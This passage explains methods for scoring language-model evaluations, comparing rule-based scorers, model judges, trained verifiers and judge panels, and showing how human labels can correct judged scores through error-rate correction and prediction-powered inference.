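Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, shows how much the choice of scoring method can matter. Twelve models answered 406 questions about Indian financial regulations, and Pall scored the same stored answers in three ways. The first used a rule that compares words and numbers. In the second, Microsoft's small phi4-mini model determined the final result for every question except the yes-or-no ones, which the rule scored. The third accepted an answer if either the rule or the model did. The table gives each score with the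 model's rank in brackets.

| Model | Rule | Model judge | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7% (1) | 89.7% (9) | 96.5% (8) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7% (3) | 88.6% (10) | 98.0% (1) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.8% (6) | 87.2% (12) | 94.1% (12) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% (10) | 94.8% (1) | 96.5% (8) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 75.1% (12) | 92.4% (7) | 98.0% (1) |

Across all twelve models, the rankings under the rule and under the judge had a correlation of −0.27. With so few models, this is compatible with no relationship, but the rankings clearly don't match as closely as a reader of either leaderboard would expect. Scores also spanned only 3.9 points under the third scheme, compared with 14.5 under the rule, because the third scheme can only raise scores.

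DeepSeek's rise from last place to joint first depends on phi4-mini, which accepted 93 of the 99 DeepSeek answers that the rule had rejected on the questions phi4-mini reviewed. Pall checked 174 verdicts on which phi4-mini and a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, disagreed, and sided with phi4-mini in only 43.1% of them. Fourteen of these disputes concerned DeepSeek's rejected answers. Phi4-mini accepted ten of the fourteen answers, and Pall considered seven of those acceptances wrong. The tie for first place is therefore weak evidence about DeepSeek, although most of the 93 acceptances may still be right, because disputed cases are harder than average.

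The rule isn't a safe standard either, because one of its steps accepts an answer that shares enough wording with the key. It would probably pass "sixty days of receipt" when the key is "thirty days of receipt". Phi4-mini rejected between 2.8% and 13.5% of the answers that the rule had accepted, depending on which model wrote them. Pall treats neither ranking as correct and recommends publishing both. Publishing both shows how much the results depend on the scorer, but readers still need human labels to know which score is more accurate.

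### Models trained to compare answers

Developers can train a small model on examples of answers, keys and verdicts instead of prompting a general one. Such a verifier takes little compute to run, and xVerify and CompassVerifier are two examples. According to Gupta and Joshi, specialised verifiers are more accurate than general models but still miss some valid ways of writing an answer. On hard cases, accuracy fell by about 20 points for general models and by 8 points for the best systems.

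*A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that can run without a graphics processor. It correctly judged 85.0% of 1,566 answers that people had labelled, compared with 90.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, 90.2% for GPT-5.5 and between 82.8% and 84.3% for smaller commercial models. The test answers came from the researchers' own dataset, which may have favoured the verifier they trained. Using GPT-5.5 to check one model's answers to 32 benchmarks would have cost about $324, compared with $49 for GPT-5.4 mini.

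The verifier was less sensitive than rules to the wording of the prompt. Lee, Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on POPE, a set of questions about images, using two evaluation programs and two prompts. Scores ranged from 0 to 88.4 with the programs' own rules, but only from 87.1 to 91.5 with the verifier. A verifier can accept a correct answer in an unexpected format, but it can't compensate for a prompt that makes the model answer worse. On another benchmark, MMStar, the verifier's scores still varied by 14.3 points, almost as much as those from the rules.

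A more accurate verifier isn't always much more useful in training. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify, but that using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. One likely reason is that the model learned during training to put its answers in the box that Math-Verify looks for, so Math-Verify missed fewer correct answers. Finished models scored on a benchmark may not have learned this format, so a better verifier may matter more there.

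### Humanity's Last Exam

Chandak and colleagues note that Humanity's Last Exam also relies on answer matching. The matching model doesn't need as much expertise as the question writers, because it is given their answers. It still needs enough knowledge to recognise two names for the same compound or two forms of the same expression.

On an exam this hard, false accepts matter most for models that fail most of the questions. If a model answers 10% of the questions correctly and the matcher accepts 2% of wrong answers, false accepts add 1.8 points to its score, nearly a fifth of the true score. For a model that answers 75% correctly, they add half a point. A better matcher can't fix the disputed answers in the exam's key, so correcting the key would probably improve accuracy more for the strongest models' scores.

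## Panels of judges and correction with human labels

Model judges make mistakes even with a good prompt and an answer key. An evaluator can try to reduce these mistakes by having several judges vote, or can keep one judge and correct its score using human labels for a sample of the outputs.

### Why a vote can help

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. With nine such judges, the vote would be right 98% of the time.

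The gain comes from judges outvoting one another's mistakes. If all three always make the same mistakes, the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as each judge alone.

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The panel cost less than a seventh as much to run as GPT-4 Turbo. On three sets of factual questions with answer keys, its agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4.

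Voting added little, since the best single member scored 0.75, 0.90 and 0.87 on the three sets, almost the same as the panel. Part of GPT-4's low score on the first set came from its prompt, because an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.63 to 0.73. The gap between the panel's scores and human scores did vary less across the tested models. On one set of harder questions, its standard deviation was 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone, so the panel's rankings should be more reliable.

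### Nine judges and two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much judges' mistakes overlap. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

For every two judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If φ is the average correlation and k the number of judges, then

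effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging k independent errors divides their variance by k, or by a smaller number, the effective votes, if the errors are correlated. The correlation φ was 0.391, so nine judges counted as 9 / 4.13 = 2.18 effective votes. Five judges counted as 1.96, and with this φ no panel could exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges had similar individual error rates but made their mistakes independently, the vote was right about 94% of the time. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But an evaluator needs trusted labels to know which judge is best. A panel offers some protection against choosing a poor one, since it was 4.5 points better than its average member on the first dataset.

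All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. When at least one judge disagreed, the panel's accuracy fell to 63.1%, so disagreement is a useful sign that a person should check an output.

Using judges from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.39 between judges from different companies and about 0.44 between judges from the same company, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60). Asking the judges to reason first raised the average correlation to 0.46. Kohli also tried weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy and estimating each judge's typical errors. The best stable method closed only 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

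Ambiguous questions could explain some of this overlap, because the sample deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, and to 1.99 on RewardBench's pairs of answers.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 judges on the same three datasets of sentences and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. The count depends on what the panel is for. When the researchers compared the panel's split of votes with the split among people, the 32 judges were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people. They also raised the accuracy of a panel of the five or seven most accurate judges by 0.1 to 1.1 points when they replaced one or two of them with less accurate judges that made different mistakes.

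### Correcting a score for known error rates

A panel is still a scorer with a false-reject rate r and a false-accept rate f, so an evaluator can correct its score in the same way as a single judge's. Solving the formula for an observed score s gives the true accuracy:

a = (s − f) / (1 − r − f)

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction, which dates from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

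Suppose a judge accepts 720 of a model's 1,000 outputs, so s is 0.72. People label another 200 outputs from the same model and find 140 right and 60 wrong. The judge rejects 14 of the right ones (r = 0.10) and accepts 18 of the wrong ones (f = 0.30). The corrected accuracy is (0.72 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.30) = 0.70.

If a second model also scores 0.72 but the judge accepts 40% of its wrong answers, its true accuracy is (0.72 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.64. Reusing the first model's error rates would give 0.70 and hide the six-point difference between the models. A judge's error rates commonly differ between models, for instance when it favours its own answers, so an evaluator has to measure them separately for each model under test.

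Correcting two models with the same error rates can be worse than making no correction. In the biology comparison described earlier, one judge's raw scores wrongly put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen. When Fiedler corrected both models with the same error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 19 to 49. The correction divides by 1 − r − f, so a small value of 1 − r − f magnifies any mistake in the rates. Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which is too wide to be useful.

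Testing whether the judge's error rates differ between models can also miss a problem. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and Fiedler found no statistically significant difference in how well the judge graded them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

The labelled outputs should also come from the same mix of questions used to compute the score. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without an answer key that rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter. Error rates measured on easy questions would be badly wrong for a hard benchmark.

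### How precise the corrected score is

A corrected score is uncertain because the evaluator has only estimates of s, r and f. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[s(1 − s)/n + (1 − a)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + a² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (1 − r − f)²

where n is the number of outputs that only the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right outputs that people labelled. In the example, these are 1,000, 60 and 140, which gives a 95% interval of 70% plus or minus 9.4 points.

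The 200 human labels alone also give 70%, with a narrower interval of plus or minus 6.4 points. Even if the judge scored unlimited outputs, its corrected score would have an interval of plus or minus 8.2 points.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected score is more precise than the human labels alone. If the judge's two error rates are equal, both have to be below about 15%. If both are 10%, the corrected score is more precise only when the model's true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met the condition for greater precision, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, which suggests that the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

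### Prediction-powered inference

The correction above uses human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, although the labels are also direct evidence of the model's accuracy. Prediction-powered inference uses both kinds of information. The evaluator averages the judge's scores over many outputs, then adds the average gap between the human and the judge on a small labelled sample:

a ≈ average judge score on many outputs + average of (human label − judge score) on the labelled sample

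In the example, people accepted 140 of the 200 labelled outputs and the judge accepted 144 (126 correctly and 18 wrongly). The average gap is −4/200, or −0.02, so the estimate is 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70. The method also works for scores on a scale, such as 1 to 5.

A refinement, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. With a weight of zero, the estimate is the average of the human labels. If the evaluator chooses the best weight, which is about one half here, the estimate is at least as precise as one based on the human labels alone.

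The table gives approximate intervals for the example.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 72% | 69% to 75% |
| Human labels alone | 70% | 64% to 76% |
| Correction for r and f | 70% | 61% to 79% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 70% | 64% to 76% |
| The same, with the best weight | 70% | 65% to 75% |

The raw score has the narrowest interval only because its calculation treats every verdict as correct. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the correction for r and f.

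The correction for r and f has an advantage over adding the gap when the labelled sample isn't typical of the outputs being scored. Suppose the judge's error rates stay the same, but the labelled outputs come from an older set of which only half were right. The judge would accept 60% of those, so the gap would be −0.10. Adding that gap to the new score of 0.72 would give 0.62, whereas the correction for r and f would still give 0.70. An evaluator can avoid the problem by drawing the labelled sample at random from the outputs being scored.

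### How many human labels a judge can replace

Expert labels are expensive, so evaluators hope that a judge can replace most of them. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved a limit that depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. Combining n human labels with the judge's verdicts can give an estimate at most as precise as n / (1 − ρ²) human labels alone would give, however many outputs the judge scores. In the example, ρ² is 0.375, so the 200 labels could be worth at most 320.

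Their main theorem shows that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most one half. No correction of this kind can then cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

The theorem assumes that every output is either right or wrong and that the judge's verdict is too. It also assumes that the evaluator randomly chooses which outputs people label, and that the correction doesn't use the content of the questions and is unbiased, meaning right on average whatever the judge's error rates. "No more accurate" means the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's outputs.

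To see why the limit exists, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 outputs right, and a judge gives the correct verdict on 90 of them. A judge that accepted everything would reach that figure without providing any information. A much better judge might reject all 10 wrong outputs but also reject 10 right ones, so an output it rejects is as likely to be right as wrong. For this judge ρ² is 0.44, which makes each human label worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. As a model's errors become rarer, the judge has to make fewer mistakes too, or its errors will hide the model's.

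Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving in human labels on two benchmarks. On MMLU, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B each served as the judge, with its answers replacing the key. These judges less than doubled the value of a human label, except when they evaluated a far weaker model, Llama 2 7B. The increase was often much smaller, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model it evaluated. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 judged six models and nearly doubled the value of a human label for some of them, but did not fully double it for any.

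Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped only a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge on MMLU, a human label combined with the judge's output was worth less than two human labels alone when the model being evaluated was about as capable as the judge or more so. It was worth slightly more than two for Llama 3 70B, which is about five points less accurate than the judge.

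A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model can save more human labels. For prediction-powered inference, Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, each human label is worth at most 2/ε labels used without the judge. An answer key can make ε very small. If a judge with the key misjudges 2% of the answers from a model that gets 25% wrong, ε is 0.08 and the limit is 25. The limit is therefore tightest when a judge evaluates a stronger model without a key.

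### Results outside the theorem's assumptions

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same correlation to plan how many labels to collect. If an evaluation would need n* human ratings without a judge, adding a judge can reduce that number to no less than n*(1 − ρ²). With n* = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, the minimum is 60, and an evaluator who has the judge score 2,000 outputs needs about 65. This saving is larger than the theorem allows for a judge no better than the model, because such a judge can't have a ρ² above 0.5. The evaluator needs a pilot study to estimate ρ², and a poor estimate would make the plan too optimistic.

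Choosing which outputs people label can improve on random sampling, which the theorem assumes. Kim recommends collecting more human ratings on the kinds of output where the judge is less reliable. This reduced the total by up to 12.9% when the judge's reliability varied greatly, but by only about 2% when it varied moderately. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports up to 28% less squared error than random sampling, with the largest gains when labels were few. However, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found no selection rule that was best on every dataset, and random sampling remained competitive.

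Another approach accepts some bias in exchange for a more stable estimate. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use the labelled sample to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates. They then find the combination of accuracy and error rates that best fits all the data, keeping the error rates within those ranges. This reduced squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, again mostly when labels were scarce.

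If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, reducing it by 30% is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as many labels. These methods are useful, but none of the results shows that a judge can replace most human labels when it evaluates a model stronger than itself.

### When judges alone can rank models

An evaluator who only wants to know which model is better may not need the true scores. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) uses geometry to work out when judges alone can recover a true ranking. With right-or-wrong scoring, they can do so under the conditions given earlier, that the judge has the same error rates for every model and that r and f add up to less than 1. Each observed score then lies between f (every output wrong) and 1 − r (every output right), and a better model always scores higher, so the evaluator can rank the models without knowing r or f.

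These conditions aren't enough when a judge scores outputs on three or more levels. With three levels, such as poor (0), fair (1) and good (2), the possible results form a triangle instead of a line, and different assumptions about its corners can produce different rankings.

| Model | Judged poor | Judged fair | Judged good | Average if the judge is always right | Average if it marks a quarter of fair outputs as poor |
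|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| B | 35% | 25% | 40% | 1.05 | 1.13 |

Model B is better if every verdict is correct. But if the judge marks a quarter of fair outputs as poor and makes no other mistakes, model A is better. The judge treats both models alike in each case. Its scores can't show which case is true, so people would have to label some of the outputs to find out.

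Even right-or-wrong scoring can fail if the judge doesn't meet the conditions. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and uses its own answers as the key. Models A and B both answer those 80 correctly, and A gets five more right while B gets ten more. Their wrong answers all match the judge's, 15 for A and 10 for B, so A scores 95 and B scores 90, although B is more accurate. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking always reverses on two-option questions when the models correctly answer every question that the judge does. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for MMLU substantially changed the order of the top ten models.

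A judge whose verdicts match human labels on 85% of each model's outputs could still score a model 15 points too high or too low. Two models would have to be more than 30 points apart for that agreement rate alone to guarantee that the judge ranks them correctly.

### What to report with a judged score

Readers need information about the judge and the human labels to correct a judged score or tell how far to trust it. The table shows what an evaluator could report for the example above.

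| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact model version, settings and date of use |
| Prompt | Full text, and whether it included an answer key |
| Raw score | 720 of 1,000 outputs accepted (72%) |
| Human labels | 200 outputs from the same model, chosen at random: 140 right, 60 wrong |
| False accepts | 18 of 60 (30%, 95% interval 20% to 43%) |
| False rejects | 14 of 140 (10%, 95% interval 6% to 16%) |
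| Corrected score | 70% (95% interval 65% to 75%), by weighted prediction-powered inference |

Only 60 of the 200 labels are for wrong outputs, so the estimate of the false-accept rate is imprecise. The interval for that rate includes 40%, so these labels can't rule out the less favourable error rate considered earlier.

Fiedler recommends that researchers comparing models report the judge's error rates for each model, an interval for the difference in 1 − r − f between the models, and whether the correction used separate or shared labels for them. If the judge is poor at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, or much better at it for one model than for another, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking the method with the most favourable result.
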